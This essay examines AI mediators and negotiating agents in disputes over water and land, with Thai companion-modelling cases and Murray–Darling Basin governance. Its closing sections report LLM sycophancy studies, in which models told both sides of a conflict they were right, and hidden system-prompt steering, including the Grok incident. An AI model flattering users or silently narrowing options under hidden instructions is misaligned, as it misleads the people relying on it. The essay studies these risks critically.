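*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) had an AI or a human mediator prepare 38 students for a fictional dispute between roommates, and measured mainly how confident and prepared the students felt. *ProMediate* (2025) tracks how the attitudes of several simulated parties shift as they negotiate. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found little substantive disagreement when LLMs deliberate with each other, so simulated stakeholders may be much easier to mediate than real ones.

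### Agents that bargain for people

Some experiments with negotiating agents have measured joint gains directly. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Players exchanged coloured chips, with each colour worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three rounds, each with a different kind of help from the same LLM: an advisor that suggested offers, a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and a delegate that made the offers itself.

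People most often preferred the advisor (44%) and least often the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gain. Players often changed or ignored good suggestions from the advisor and the coach. Use of the delegates also raised the gains of players without help by 21.6%, so the delegates did not simply take from the others.

In this game, the software had the exact value of each chip to its player. An agent for the fishers would have only the preferences they had managed to explain, and they would have good reason to overrule it if it gave away the April release. The advantage of full delegation may therefore be much smaller in a negotiation over a river.

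Agents also have weaknesses as bargainers. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early on but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave agents strong or weak fallbacks and found that most ignored them. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices. Such an agent, bargaining for the fishers, could reject a poor offer even though no agreement would be worse for them. The Nash bargaining formula avoids this mistake. Newer models may do better.

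### When one side has the stronger model

The clearest test of unequal agents is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which the AI company had its model Claude buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and how. Their agents then bargained without consulting them again, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In the market where the deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

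Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. The median price was $12, and for the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

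The people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The participants were colleagues at the company that makes both models, and they were trading things they wanted to get rid of, so the sums are weak evidence about water rights. But fishers who lost ten days of flow because of a weaker agent would have even less chance of noticing, since they could not look up the terms of the same deal elsewhere.

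Better instructions made less difference. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who told their agents to be aggressive did not pay less. Other evidence suggests that the person using the agent still matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which results varied substantially with who had delegated the task. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined the agents' instructions. After about 120,000 negotiations, its organisers concluded that established negotiation theory still applies to AI agents. If so, a party that has an experienced negotiator write its instructions probably keeps some of its advantage.

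*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models bargained better in simulated consumer markets, and that the seller's choice of model affected the outcome more than the buyer's. So the same upgrade may help one side more than the other.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies: giving everyone access to a basic agent, and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. These should be easier to apply in a river basin than in an open market, because the parties are known and the sponsor could pay for the same model for each of them. Sharing a model would not make their fallbacks equal if talks fail, and a well-funded irrigators' association could still use a better model in private to plan its offers.

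### No trial on a real river

No published trial appears to have tested an LLM as a mediator in a real dispute over water or land, or as a negotiator for one of the parties. Galaz and colleagues mention moderation as a possible use in water decisions, and Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues simulated a reservoir debate without any real farmers. *Can AI find peace in water conflicts?* (2026), from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, describes a study in which LLMs analysed more than 2,000 cases of conflict and cooperation over shared rivers between 1951 and 2019. Their analysis may help human mediators learn from past disputes.

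A sensible first trial would be small and easy to reverse, such as having an AI mediate how the farms on one canal take turns using water during a dry month. Similar canals could have a human mediator, or a human who helps for the same amount of time without proposing terms. Researchers could then compare how much water each farm received, whether the agreement lasted, and how satisfied people were.

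### Should an AI mediate?

The practical case for an AI mediator is strong. It can interview hundreds of people in private, at any hour, and explain a plan as many times as they need. It could also lower language barriers. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a European project for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants, which found that 92–96% of sentences in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Most reports about dams are probably no easier to read.

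Tessler and colleagues warn that the model that predicts participants' rankings could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Those people's votes would then not quite match their views. Letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings would reduce the problem.

Summaries can also leave out dissent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave several LLMs 1,000 opinions on a question and found that every model represented self-described minority views less well than other views. Nobody had a chance to criticize these summaries before they were final. The Habermas Machine's statements, which were revised after criticism, gave minorities more than their share of weight, so a chance to object seems to make a real difference. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems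 by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction. This is good advice because people who are pleased with the result may outnumber those whose objections were left out.

Giving an AI mediator the standing to mediate is harder. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) describes mediation as a voluntary and private process in which a neutral person helps the parties reach their own settlement. Fishers have little reason to regard a system as neutral if the irrigation agency chose it, however fair its suggestions are. Many people may not want an AI mediator at all. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, though they were reacting to a description and had not tried it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human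 relationships in deliberation. These relationships matter a lot to neighbours who will share a canal for decades, but the Habermas Machine's participants never met.

A human mediator chosen by all the parties could avoid some of these problems by using an LLM for the private interviews and first drafts. The mediator would decide what to put to the group and take responsibility for it. Before the others see any draft, each party should be able to check the passages based on its own interview and remove anything it said in confidence.

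## Power among participants: two cases from Thailand

A chance to check the mediator's draft helps the fishers only if they dare to object to it. A fisher who owes money to the largest irrigator may approve whatever it says. The irrigator may also have steered the talks long before anyone wrote a draft. Barnaud, Van Paassen and colleagues (2010), in *Dealing with power games in a companion modelling process*, list several ways in which strong participants do this. At the invented reservoir, they might look like this:

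- Choosing who attends: the irrigators' association draws up the guest list and leaves out the fishers.
- Staying away: the town sends nobody, so the others cannot agree on anything that binds it.
- Denying the problem: the irrigators insist that the river has enough water, and the dry side channel never gets onto the agenda.
- Dominating the talk: one confident speaker proposes a plan, and the people who doubt it keep quiet.
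- Controlling what is carried out: the agency that works the gates accepts an April release and then never makes it.

Parties can often make such moves because they have a strong fallback. Weaker parties have some power too, since they can join forces behind someone the others respect or threaten to make trouble.

All five moves occurred in two companion-modelling projects that Cécile Barnaud and her colleagues ran among ethnic minorities in the highlands of northern Thailand. Both combined role-playing games with agent-based models, and in both the researchers tried to make sure poor farmers were heard.

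### Irrigation in Mae Salaep

Mae Salaep is an Akha village in Chiang Rai Province. The researchers started there in 2002 with soil erosion. The villagers thought that perennial crops might help, so they asked for a second round of modelling on how to afford them, and then for a third on how to water them.

Farmers in the village irrigate through thin plastic pipes that run downhill from the creeks, and each creek can supply one to three plantations. About 15 years earlier, the better-off families had planted the first irrigated lychee orchards and declared that first come, first served was an ancestral custom. Once a farmer had laid a pipe in a creek, nobody else could take water upstream of it. Some poorer farmers had since planted lychees they could not irrigate. Most did not openly question the rule, partly because they borrowed money from the better-off clans or worked on their land.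 The poorest households had a cash income of about $200 a year, slightly less than they needed to survive, while the well-off had about $1,160.

Two leaders mattered most. One represented the village on the sub-district council, which pays for small waterworks. He had recently made a deal with an outside investor, who bought a large piece of village land to grow Oolong tea, which needs a lot of water. The other led the village's Christians, about 60% of its people, and was known for trying out new farming methods and helping poor households. It was originally his idea to use the project to discuss water.

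After interviewing about two dozen farmers, the researchers picked 12 villagers for a three-day workshop in 2005. They chose people from rich, middling and poor farms, and made sure no group was represented by only one shy person. Several women, for instance, spoke more freely beside people they knew.

In the game, the villagers played farmers much like themselves under the existing rule. The well-off players rushed to install pipes and then refused to let anyone take water upstream. Before the game, well-off farmers had repeatedly told the researchers that the village had no water problem, but that claim was hard to maintain after everyone had watched the shortage develop. "No need to say anything," the Christian leader said. Barnaud and colleagues think that in an ordinary meeting the elite could have kept the subject off the agenda. The researchers had also built the game from private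 interviews rather than a group discussion, so that the elite could not decide what went into it.

Even then, nobody in the group discussion blamed the first-come-first-served rule. People said they had no money for pipes, though in private the same people quickly blamed the rule. The council representative did most of the talking and proposed a single large reservoir above the village. Others suspected it would benefit only a few farmers, but said nothing. The Christian leader also kept silent until the facilitator asked whether anyone had a different suggestion.

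He then proposed several small weirs (low dams) across different creeks, with a group of farmers sharing the water from each. He explained later that the well-off clans would never have accepted an attack on their rule. New weirs would provide more water, which could be shared under new rules. All the participants voted for the weirs except one, whose land lay above the creeks.

The villagers still had to decide how to share the water. When the researchers ran simulations for all 12 players, the council representative pushed through shares proportional to plantation size. Suppose a weir supplies 60 units to three farms with 6, 3 and 1 hectares of lychees, and each hectare needs 10 units.

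| Farm | Water needed | Share by plantation size | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hectares | 60 | 36 | 20 |
| 3 hectares | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| 1 hectare | 10 | 6 | 20 |

Sharing water by farm size gives every farm the same 60% of what it needs, but the most water goes to the families who could afford to plant the most trees, which the earlier rule had helped them do. Equal shares would give the smallest farm 10 units more than it needs.

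Three weeks later, the researchers repeated the simulations with smaller groups of similar farmers. These groups agreed at once on equal shares and added that farmers could lend water they did not need. The farmers had evidently kept talking between the sessions. One respected old man from a well-off clan had told other villagers that he favoured equal shares, to keep the peace.

The argument continued after the workshops. Three months after the last one, the council representative was inclined to take his single reservoir to the sub-district council instead of the weirs. Ten months after the last workshop, he and the Christian leader were working together and had submitted a project that took account of small farmers without water. The council's president refused to fund it. She had come late to the workshop and discouraged the villagers more than she listened to them.

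The project therefore changed what the village asked for, but did not get the weirs built. The players also had a weak claim to speak for the village, because the researchers had chosen all 12 of them and other villagers did not regard them as their representatives. Some players said that people who had missed the game did not think in the same cooperative way. The main facilitator did much of the evaluation herself, although van Paassen joined later to carry out an external one. Without a similar village for comparison, it is hard to know how much the game contributed. The Christian leader might have put together a similar proposal anyway, but probably not with the council representative's help.

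### A new park in Nan

In Nan, another northern province, the strongest party was a state official. The government had been setting up Nanthaburi National Park since 1996 and planned to open it officially in 2007. Two Mien villages lay near its future boundary. Thai law at that time allowed no human activity in a national park except tourism, so the villagers stood to lose the bamboo shoots, mushrooms, medicinal plants and palm fruit they gathered in the forest. Officers of the Royal Forestry Department had earlier made informal agreements that let the villagers gather in some areas. The park's chief was reluctant to do the same.

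The researchers interviewed about 30 people over four months in 2006, before they held any workshop. Barnaud, Trébuil and colleagues (2008), in *Area study prior to companion modelling to integrate multiple interests*, argue that such a study shows the obstacles to a fair outcome, so that the organisers can adapt the process. In Nan, it showed that the villagers' interests differed. The poorest households had little or no land and depended on the forest for food and cash. Without the forest, they would have to leave for low-paid work in town. A middle group lived mainly from farming and worried most about losing fields to the park, though the researchers thought this risk was fairly low. The well-off had litchi or coffee plantations and businesses outside farming, and did not feel threatened.

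Most village leaders were well-off. More than a third of the two communities depended heavily on gathering forest products, but one leader told the researchers that nobody did this any more and that people preferred to buy food in town. If the park's chief had consulted only the leaders, as seemed likely, he might never have heard about the gathering.

*Equity, Power Games, and Legitimacy* (Barnaud and Van Paassen, 2013) describes several choices the researchers made to prevent this. They selected the participants themselves. When they went through the list with village leaders, the leaders consistently called it pointless to invite poor farmers with little education. The researchers also held workshops for villagers alone before any joint meeting, because a divided group would have been in a weak position against the park's officers. The foresters and park rangers had their own workshop.

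In the villagers' workshops, the game and a card-ranking exercise brought up the gathering of forest products, which a general discussion might have missed. Several leaders realised that gathering was vital to their poorer neighbours. They also noticed that it could help their own case, because the villages' rules against taking too much might convince park officials that villagers could look after a forest.

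Small groups made it easier to speak, but the effect did not always last. Two poor women said in a small group that forest products mattered more to them as food than as something to sell. In the plenary session immediately afterwards, they said the opposite. They later explained in private interviews that a village leader, on whom they depended as a patron, had asked them to. Anyone who attended only the plenary would have recorded their view wrongly, and without the interviews the researchers would not have known why the women's answer changed.

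The park's chief had the strongest fallback, because without an agreement he could apply the law. The researchers worked hard to persuade him that talks were in his interest. He did have reason to fear the conflict, since villagers had started forest fires and shot rangers, and he could lose his job if it got out of control.

### A forest without a boundary

*Spatial representations are not neutral* (Barnaud, Le Page and colleagues, 2013) describes the final workshop, which brought villagers, foresters and park rangers together. It began with a game on an invented map. The players could mark the park's boundary with movable sticks, which the researchers hoped would make the subject less threatening. The park's officers placed the boundary without consulting the villagers. Discussion of other issues went well for a time, then returned to the boundary and stalled. One village leader said it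 was pointless to talk until somebody had fixed the boundary.

The next day, the facilitators asked everyone to imagine a forest with no boundary that they had to manage together. They used an agent-based model with 15 households, five of each type, which farmed, gathered forest products and looked for work in town over ten simulated years. They ran the model under three sets of rules. The table gives averages from 30 runs in baht, the Thai currency, but the participants saw only one run for each set of rules.

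| Gathering | Clearing forest for fields | Cash of poorest households | Cash of middle households | Poorest households' forest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | No | −413 | −120 | 7,460 |
| Limited | No | 16,093 | 15,787 | 15,100 |
| Limited | Yes | −10,640 | 4,413 | 6,880 |

Clearing the forest made the well-off households about a third richer but ruined the poorest. On this evidence, the park and the poorest villagers both had reason to protect the forest, and the people who gained from clearing it were those with money to plant orchards.

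The benefit of limited gathering came largely from one assumption about regrowth. In the model, a patch of forest holds up to three units of produce. If gatherers leave at least one unit, the patch is full again the next year, but if they take everything, only one unit grows back. Over ten years, a full patch therefore yields 20 units to people who always leave one, and 12 to people who take all they can. The participants said this matched what they knew of the forest. Their agreement was a reasonable check for a model meant to start a conversation, but it is weak evidence of how much gathering the forest could sustain.

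The conversation did improve. The two sides wrote and signed a memorandum stating that they shared an interest in avoiding overuse of forest products, limiting clearance and preventing fires, and should discuss these matters together in future. The well-off villagers signed too, hoping that better relations with the park would help them when the boundary was next discussed. Several participants named the memorandum as one of the best results of the project, but its value was only symbolic because it gave no one the right to gather forest products.

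Barnaud and colleagues suspect that the map encouraged people to argue about dividing the land, and that graphs of income and forest cover helped them look for joint gains. They also acknowledge the simpler explanation that the park really was about to fix its boundary. Only a trial with similar groups, some using maps and others graphs, could distinguish between these explanations.

Setting the boundary aside also favored some participants over others. The chief had already said that he would feel more comfortable meeting the villagers about forest rules than about the boundary. Dropping the subject kept him in the discussions and let the gatherers be heard, but the middle households, who feared for their fields, had to wait. The subject could not be put off indefinitely, because under the *National Park Act B.E. 2562* (2019), the decree that creates a park must include a map of its boundary.

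The deadline that made the conflict urgent was less firm than it had seemed. According to Thai Holiday Guide's *Nanthaburi National Park*, a travel page reviewed in July 2026, the park has rangers and an office but still lacks full legal status. The delay may have been unrelated to the workshops.

### The facilitator's dilemma

Treating everyone alike would have failed the two women in Nan. The same invitation for all would have brought the people the leaders wanted, and giving everyone the same turn to speak would have recorded the leader's opinion three times. Neutral rules tend to preserve the existing balance of power. The researchers changed that balance in other people's villages by choosing the players, designing the game around the problems of the poor and coaching one side before the talks. But nobody had elected them, and the main facilitator in both projects was a foreigner. *La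 participation, une légitimité en question* (2013) starts from this dilemma: facilitators who stay neutral risk being manipulated by the most powerful, while those who deliberately strengthen the weak rarely have the legitimacy to do so.

Researchers disagree about how much of this a facilitator should do. Those who put dialogue first, such as Niels Röling and Annemarie Wagemakers, see poor communication as the main obstacle. *Exploring synergies between farmers’ livelihoods, forest conservation and social equity* (Barnaud, Le Page and colleagues, 2010) summarises their view that people start from different perceptions and have to learn about each other's before they can look for a solution that suits everyone. The opposing "strategic" view is that dialogue alone lets the most influential people impose their wishes, so the facilitator has to make room for the others first.

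Both Thai cases contain good evidence for the dialogue-first view. Some poor farmers in Mae Salaep discovered that others in their small village had the same trouble getting water. One player explained that they hadn't known because everyone normally goes off to their own fields. Some well-off farmers realised that their rule would cause more and more tension, and the old man who spoke up for equal shares belonged to a clan that would have done well without them. The facilitator did not have to defeat anybody for this to happen, and one who sees every rich farmer as an opponent could easily lose such allies. Powerful people are also more likely to attend if they do not expect to be attacked.

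But talk did not persuade the council's president or protect the two women. The views are also easier to combine than the argument suggests. In Nan, the separate workshops were strategic, and they made the joint discussion possible. Where people have similar power and little to lose, a facilitator can probably skip such preparation and start with the joint discussion.

Maru, Alexandridis and Perez (2009), in *Taking ‘participatory’ in participatory modelling seriously*, give an idea of how common these problems are, using an evaluation of 18 companion-modelling projects. The evaluation was based on comments from participants, designers and outside assessors.

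| Issue | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| People responded well to the methods | 94% |
| People felt afterwards that potentially key participants were missing | 94% |
| Problems of legitimacy arose within the group | 56% |
| Somebody mentioned a risk of manipulation by participants | 44% |
| Participants saw the designers as manipulating the outcome | 17% |

The figures count every project in which an issue came up, however minor. The low figure for designers is only mildly reassuring, because participants can see a neighbour interrupting people but not which questions the modellers left out of the game. Maru and colleagues conclude that no facilitator or modeller can be neutral, and recommend a set of questions that the philosopher Werner Ulrich devised to expose such choices. Each question has two versions, such as "whose interests does this serve?" and "whose interests should it serve?"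 Another is who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. In Mae Salaep, those people included everyone outside the group of 12.

### The critical companion

Barnaud and van Paassen propose a role they call the "critical companion". The facilitator does not claim to be neutral, and works for a process in which everybody has an equal chance to state and defend their interests. The facilitator tells the participants about this aim and the assumptions behind it, so that they can accept or reject them. On this view, a facilitator earns a mandate only as participants agree to the process.

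In Nan, the researchers told people they wanted to test a way of communicating that gave everyone an equal chance to be heard. They asked villagers, leaders and park officers whether this suited them and what they would change. They interviewed participants between workshops and used the interviews to adjust the next workshop. They also kept a logbook of the assumptions behind each choice.

Barnaud and Van Paassen acknowledge the limits of this approach. Nobody can state all their assumptions, because some are too familiar to notice. The researchers had written a lot about power but much less about their own cultural values. Participants may also find the researchers' assumptions too abstract to dispute, or be too polite to contradict a visiting scientist. The researchers tried to watch for signs of silent disagreement, but this works only if they can recognize those signs.

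A harder problem is that openness can wreck the process. When the researchers explained the project to the park's chief, they stressed that calming the conflict was in his interest and did not emphasise that the project would strengthen the villagers. They never used the word "power" with the villagers. Barnaud and van Paassen acknowledge that the line between diplomacy, strategic concealment and lying is thin.

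What the chief heard was true, and he probably did gain from a calmer conflict. But if the facilitator's mandate comes from informed agreement, the chief's agreement counts for less because he didn't know that the workshops were meant to make the villagers better negotiators, which might have changed his mind. If he would have withdrawn on learning this, he cooperated without consenting. The researchers may still have been right, since he could have imposed his rules on the villagers without asking for their consent. But that is a reason for taking sides, and it can't depend on his approval.

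The approach also has no way to deal with people who refuse to talk. A few families in Nan preferred to threaten the park with violence and fire, and never met the researchers. Some scholars would pressure such people to join, but Barnaud and van Paassen would not, because their method depends on voluntary participation. The project went ahead without those families' approval, so it is unclear whose approval it needed.

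### What an AI facilitator could copy

Many of the steps that protected the weaker villagers were routine, and an AI facilitator could do them. It could compare the guest list with the household types in a survey and point out that no landless family was invited. It could hold separate sessions before a joint one, ask for other suggestions before any vote, and show results for each group instead of an average. It could also keep the logbook, and would be less likely than a tired researcher to skip a day.

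Software might ease one of the main limits in Mae Salaep. The researchers struggled to run the game with more than 15 to 20 people, and repeating it many times was too expensive. They wanted a version that villagers could play without them, but could not find anyone suitable to run it. The Christian leader declined because it was too much work. The council representative volunteered, but the researchers turned him down because they feared he would use the game for his own ends. An LLM that spoke good Akha could explain the rules to one group after another, but somebody would still have to check whether the council representative was organising the sessions.

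Private interviews transfer only partly to an LLM. An LLM that had talked to the two women separately could detect that their public statement contradicted their private one. Without the reason for the change, it might record the public statement as a considered change of mind. If it asked them about the contradiction in front of the group, it could get them into trouble with their patron. It would be safer to alert a human facilitator whom the women trust and let that person ask them alone. The women might not be willing to explain themselves to a machine.

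Other safeguards depended on local knowledge. The tea deal made the council representative's enthusiasm for a large reservoir look different, but a transcript of the meeting would not have mentioned the deal. The researchers learned about such ties by spending months in the area. An operator could give an LLM the researchers' notes, which would help until the situation changed.

The Christian leader's role is the one that software is least able to fill. An LLM could well have suggested several small weirs, perhaps sooner than he did. But poor farmers followed him, rich farmers respected him, and he knew when to keep quiet. Coming from software, the same idea might have looked like an outsider's attack on the well-off clans, or like the opinion of whoever had paid for the system. An AI facilitator could still help such a person by testing the idea overnight and showing who would gain from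 it.

An AI system would also make the problem of the park's chief worse, because it can easily give each party a different account of the talks' purpose, designed to appeal to that party. One remedy is to let all the parties read how the system has described the purpose to the others, while keeping private what they told it about themselves. The chief would then have read about strengthening the villagers and might not have attended. Organisers who adopt this rule have to accept that some talks will never start.

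No workshop method, with or without AI, would have made the council's president pay for the weirs. Before the first game, the facilitator could have asked her what kind of project the council would fund and told the villagers her answer. They could then have decided whether the game was worth three days of their time.

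## How sponsors and operators control the tool

Sponsors and operators can control a decision-support tool without winning any argument in the workshop, just as the council president in Mae Salaep could refuse to pay for the weirs. Suppose the irrigation agency at the hypothetical reservoir pays for the model and runs it. The agency can ask how to share the stored water instead of how to run the river. It can supply ten years of crop records and one year of fish counts, and assume that the next drought will be no worse than the last. It can also refuse to give the fishers a copy of the model, or never publish the results. Even a facilitator who protects every weak speaker can't correct any of this.

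A sponsor can also stop the work. *System dynamics and power* describes an African mining company that hired modellers in 2014 to help it cut costs. Its ore trucks broke down unusually often, and some managers suspected that drivers were deliberately wrecking them so that the company would have to rent more. Members of the management team then questioned whether the modellers knew enough about mining, and the company soon cancelled the project. Rouwette, who learned of the case privately, suspects that insiders who profited from the rentals were behind this, but did not check it with them, and the modellers did in fact have no mining experience. Most such cases probably go unpublished, because a cancelled model has no results to report.

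### How Australia calculated a river's needs

The Murray–Darling Basin covers more than a million square kilometres of inland Australia. People have historically diverted more than half of its available surface water, according to *Confronting a 'Post-Truth Water World' in the Murray-Darling Basin, Australia* (Grafton, Colloff and colleagues, 2020). Only about 40% of the natural flow reaches the sea, and dredgers keep the river's mouth open. In 2007, during a long drought, the federal parliament took over the states' power to limit diversions. Its Water Act created the Murray–Darling Basin Authority and required it to base the limits on the best available science.

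In outline, the Authority calculated the limits like this:

1. It chose important wetlands, floodplains and river functions.
2. It estimated how much water each one needs. A wetland might need a month-long flood in five years out of ten.
3. It used river models to estimate how much water people could take while still meeting those needs. The Act calls this the environmentally sustainable level of take.
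4. It divided that amount among the valleys as legal limits on average yearly diversions.

Each step involves a judgement. If the wetland can manage with a flood in three years out of ten, irrigators can take more water. The choice of weather records also matters. Carmody (2026) points out in *Submission Responding to the 2026 Murray-Darling Basin Plan Review Discussion Paper* that the limits are based on the climate from 1896 to 2009, so they don't account for a drier future.

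Even the size of the cut depends on the starting point. The Basin Plan of 2012 limited surface diversions to an average of 10,873 gigalitres a year (a gigalitre is a billion litres). The official cut was 2,750 gigalitres, or about 20%. Grafton and colleagues put it at 0.6%, because they compare the limit with the 10,942 gigalitres that people used to take directly from watercourses. But the limit also covers water that farm dams and tree plantations catch before it reaches a river. The official comparison includes that water in both figures, so it seems fairer.

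Richard Beasley, a barrister who assisted the later Royal Commission, describes in Legalwise Seminars' *Pull the other one, Murray-Darling is not in safe hands* how the Authority's figure fell. In 2010 the Authority said the environment needed between 4,000 and 7,000 gigalitres a year, and within a year the figure was 2,750. The Authority said it had changed its modelling, but did not release the new modelling for other scientists to check. The Commission heard that the Authority's staff had a running joke in 2011 that whatever the river needed, the figure had to start with a "2".

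For its draft plan that year, the Authority compared cuts of 2,400, 2,800 and 3,200 gigalitres. The last figure starts with a 3, so the joke may exaggerate. But the comparison could not have shown what the river would gain from a cut of 5,000 gigalitres.

### The Royal Commission's findings

South Australia is the state furthest downstream, so it suffers when the others take too much water. It set up the Royal Commission after a television programme in 2017 alleged water theft upstream. In January 2019 the commissioner, Bret Walker, concluded that the Plan was at least partly invalid. The Commissioner for the River Murray (2022) says one reason was that a political compromise had determined how much water to return to the environment. According to SBS's *Royal commission finds Murray-Darling Basin Authority 'acted unlawfully'*, Walker also found that the Authority had "completely ignored"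 climate change projections.

Walker also found secrecy over scientific decisions, describing "a secretive exercise" by a small group of board members, staff and others (quoted in the University of Adelaide's *A decade on, the same story on the Murray-Darling Basin*, 2019). He wanted the Authority to disclose the full science and let people debate it before it used its powers.

Walker also found that the Authority had "improperly pressured" CSIRO, the national science agency, to alter a report on the benefits of returning water to the river (Popovski, 2019). The Authority had paid for the report. Matthew Colloff, who led part of the project, told the Commission that the Authority had tried several times to influence the findings, according to Research Career's *MDBA accused of micro-management*. CSIRO (2019) denied that anyone had pressured it improperly.

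*Scientific integrity, public policy and water governance in the Murray-Darling Basin, Australia* (Colloff, Grafton and Williams, 2021) later described a wider pattern of "administrative capture", in which scientists have incentives to narrow their questions and debates until the science supports a policy that officials have already chosen. This is hard to prove from outside because a sponsor who corrects errors in a draft and one who wants milder findings may send similar comments. Publishing the drafts and comments would help people tell the difference.

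The Authority rejected the findings. It said that it had developed the Plan lawfully, using the best available science, and that its published reports contained extensive documentation (The Canberra Times). In a longer reply, it called the Commission's legal view "simply a different opinion" and said that Walker had no specific evidence of maladministration (InDaily, 2019). But it conceded that it could do more on transparency (The Examiner).

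The Commission's evidence was one-sided, largely because the federal government prevented federal officials from testifying. The Commission's sponsor, South Australia, also had an interest in the Plan. The state had bargained over it, and another 450 gigalitres for the environment was a key condition of its agreement, according to the South Australian Government's *Response to the Murray-Darling Basin Royal Commission Report* (2023). Beasley later became the state's Commissioner for the River Murray, and Colloff co-wrote two of the main academic critiques, so the critics are not fully independent of each other.

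The complaint about undisclosed modelling depends less on whom one trusts. An outside scientist cannot run a model with a different climate or a larger cut using only reports that describe it. The Authority could have answered much of the criticism by releasing the files.

### What the 2026 review changed

The Authority is now carrying out the first full review of the Plan, and climate change has a much larger place in it. Inside Water's *The Basin Plan review to test water limits against climate change* reports that new modelling tests whether the limits can hold in hotter, drier conditions. But the Authority's discussion paper, as quoted by Carmody, says it is "not proposing changes" to the limits in response to the range of plausible climates in 2050. The Australian Academy of Science (2026) wants the Authority to consider such changes, and the South Australian Government (2026) argues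 that the review has not properly tested whether the limits comply with the Act.

Irrigators see this differently. In *Basin Review shows smarter management, not simply 'adding water' is the answer*, the National Farmers' Federation welcomes the discussion paper's attention to causes of environmental damage other than low flow. Many farmers and small businesses told the Authority that the Plan had destroyed livelihoods.

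There has been less progress on access to the models. Carmody, whose job is to speak up for the river in South Australia, reports that a programme begun in 2022 is bringing the Basin's 24 river models onto one platform, which governments can use but the public cannot. South Australia shares its Murray model there, but New South Wales and Victoria do not share their models of the tributaries, which affect how much water reaches South Australia. The federal inspector who checks compliance with the limits cannot fully examine the states' models.

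Carmody also describes a case in which the model hides a breach. Some farms capture floodwater as it spreads across the plain. For each valley, the accounts use the same modelled long-term average for both the farms' permitted take and their actual take. If that average is 100 gigalitres and the farms capture 150, the accounts still record 100 for both and show no excess.

The Murray–Darling Basin Authority's *2026 Murray–Darling Basin Plan Review* (2026) reports 322 consultation sessions in 99 towns and 2,470 submissions, some of which questioned the transparency of the Authority's models. The Authority itself wrote the discussion paper, does much of the modelling, summarised the submissions and will recommend any changes. It publishes submissions when the submitters agree, so outsiders can at least compare many of them with its summary.

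Its chief executive, Andrew McConville, told Shepparton News in May that the Plan had used "the best evidence available at the time". In the foreword to the June report, he called the Plan "a political compact" between six governments. Both descriptions can be true, because governments can use good evidence to make a deal. But the Act required science to determine the limits, and the existence of a compact does not show how far science did so.

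The Authority's recommendations are due by the end of 2026. A separate review of the Water Act published an interim report on 5 November, and its final report is due in February. New England Times' *Basin review names urgent reforms* (2026) reports that conservationists welcomed the review's attention to the accountability of water users and state governments.

### The same controls in an LLM

An LLM tool gives its operator similar powers, but people may find them harder to notice.

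| What the operator controls | Murray–Darling | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much water to return, within a narrow range | Instructions that users do not see |
| Evidence | Climate records up to 2009 | The documents the LLM can search |
| Options | Three sizes of cut | The plans the LLM may mention |
| Access | Models closed to the public | Instructions and conversations closed to outsiders |

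Operators usually put their instructions in a system prompt, a text that the LLM receives before the user's first message. The irrigation agency could write, "Discuss plans A and B. Other plans are outside the scope of this consultation." A fisher who asked for the best plan would then get an accurate comparison of A and B, but might never hear of plan C, which suits the fishers best.

Such instructions can change people's decisions. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans discuss political questions with chatbots, some of which were instructed to lean left or right. One question was how to divide money among public services. People who used a biased chatbot moved towards its side, even if they supported the other party. The effect could be smaller for a water agency's tool, because the agency would probably use subtler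 instructions and local people know more about their river than most voters know about a city budget.

A tool's instructions can also change overnight. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. Users noticed because the answers were bizarre, but they would be much less likely to notice if a chatbot stopped mentioning one of four plans.

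In a tool like the Limpopo assistant, the choice of documents has just as much influence. If the agency leaves out a survey of stranded fish, the LLM can quote every remaining document correctly and still give a misleading answer. Publishing the list of documents would let the fishers see what was missing.

### Agreeing with whoever is typing

LLMs also tend to flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues gave LLMs both sides of the same personal conflicts. In 48% of cases, the LLM told both sides they were not in the wrong. At the reservoir, the same tool could make both the irrigators and the fishers more certain that they were right.

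Another study by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 LLMs endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering LLM became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers higher, so an operator who tunes a tool for user satisfaction may make it more flattering.

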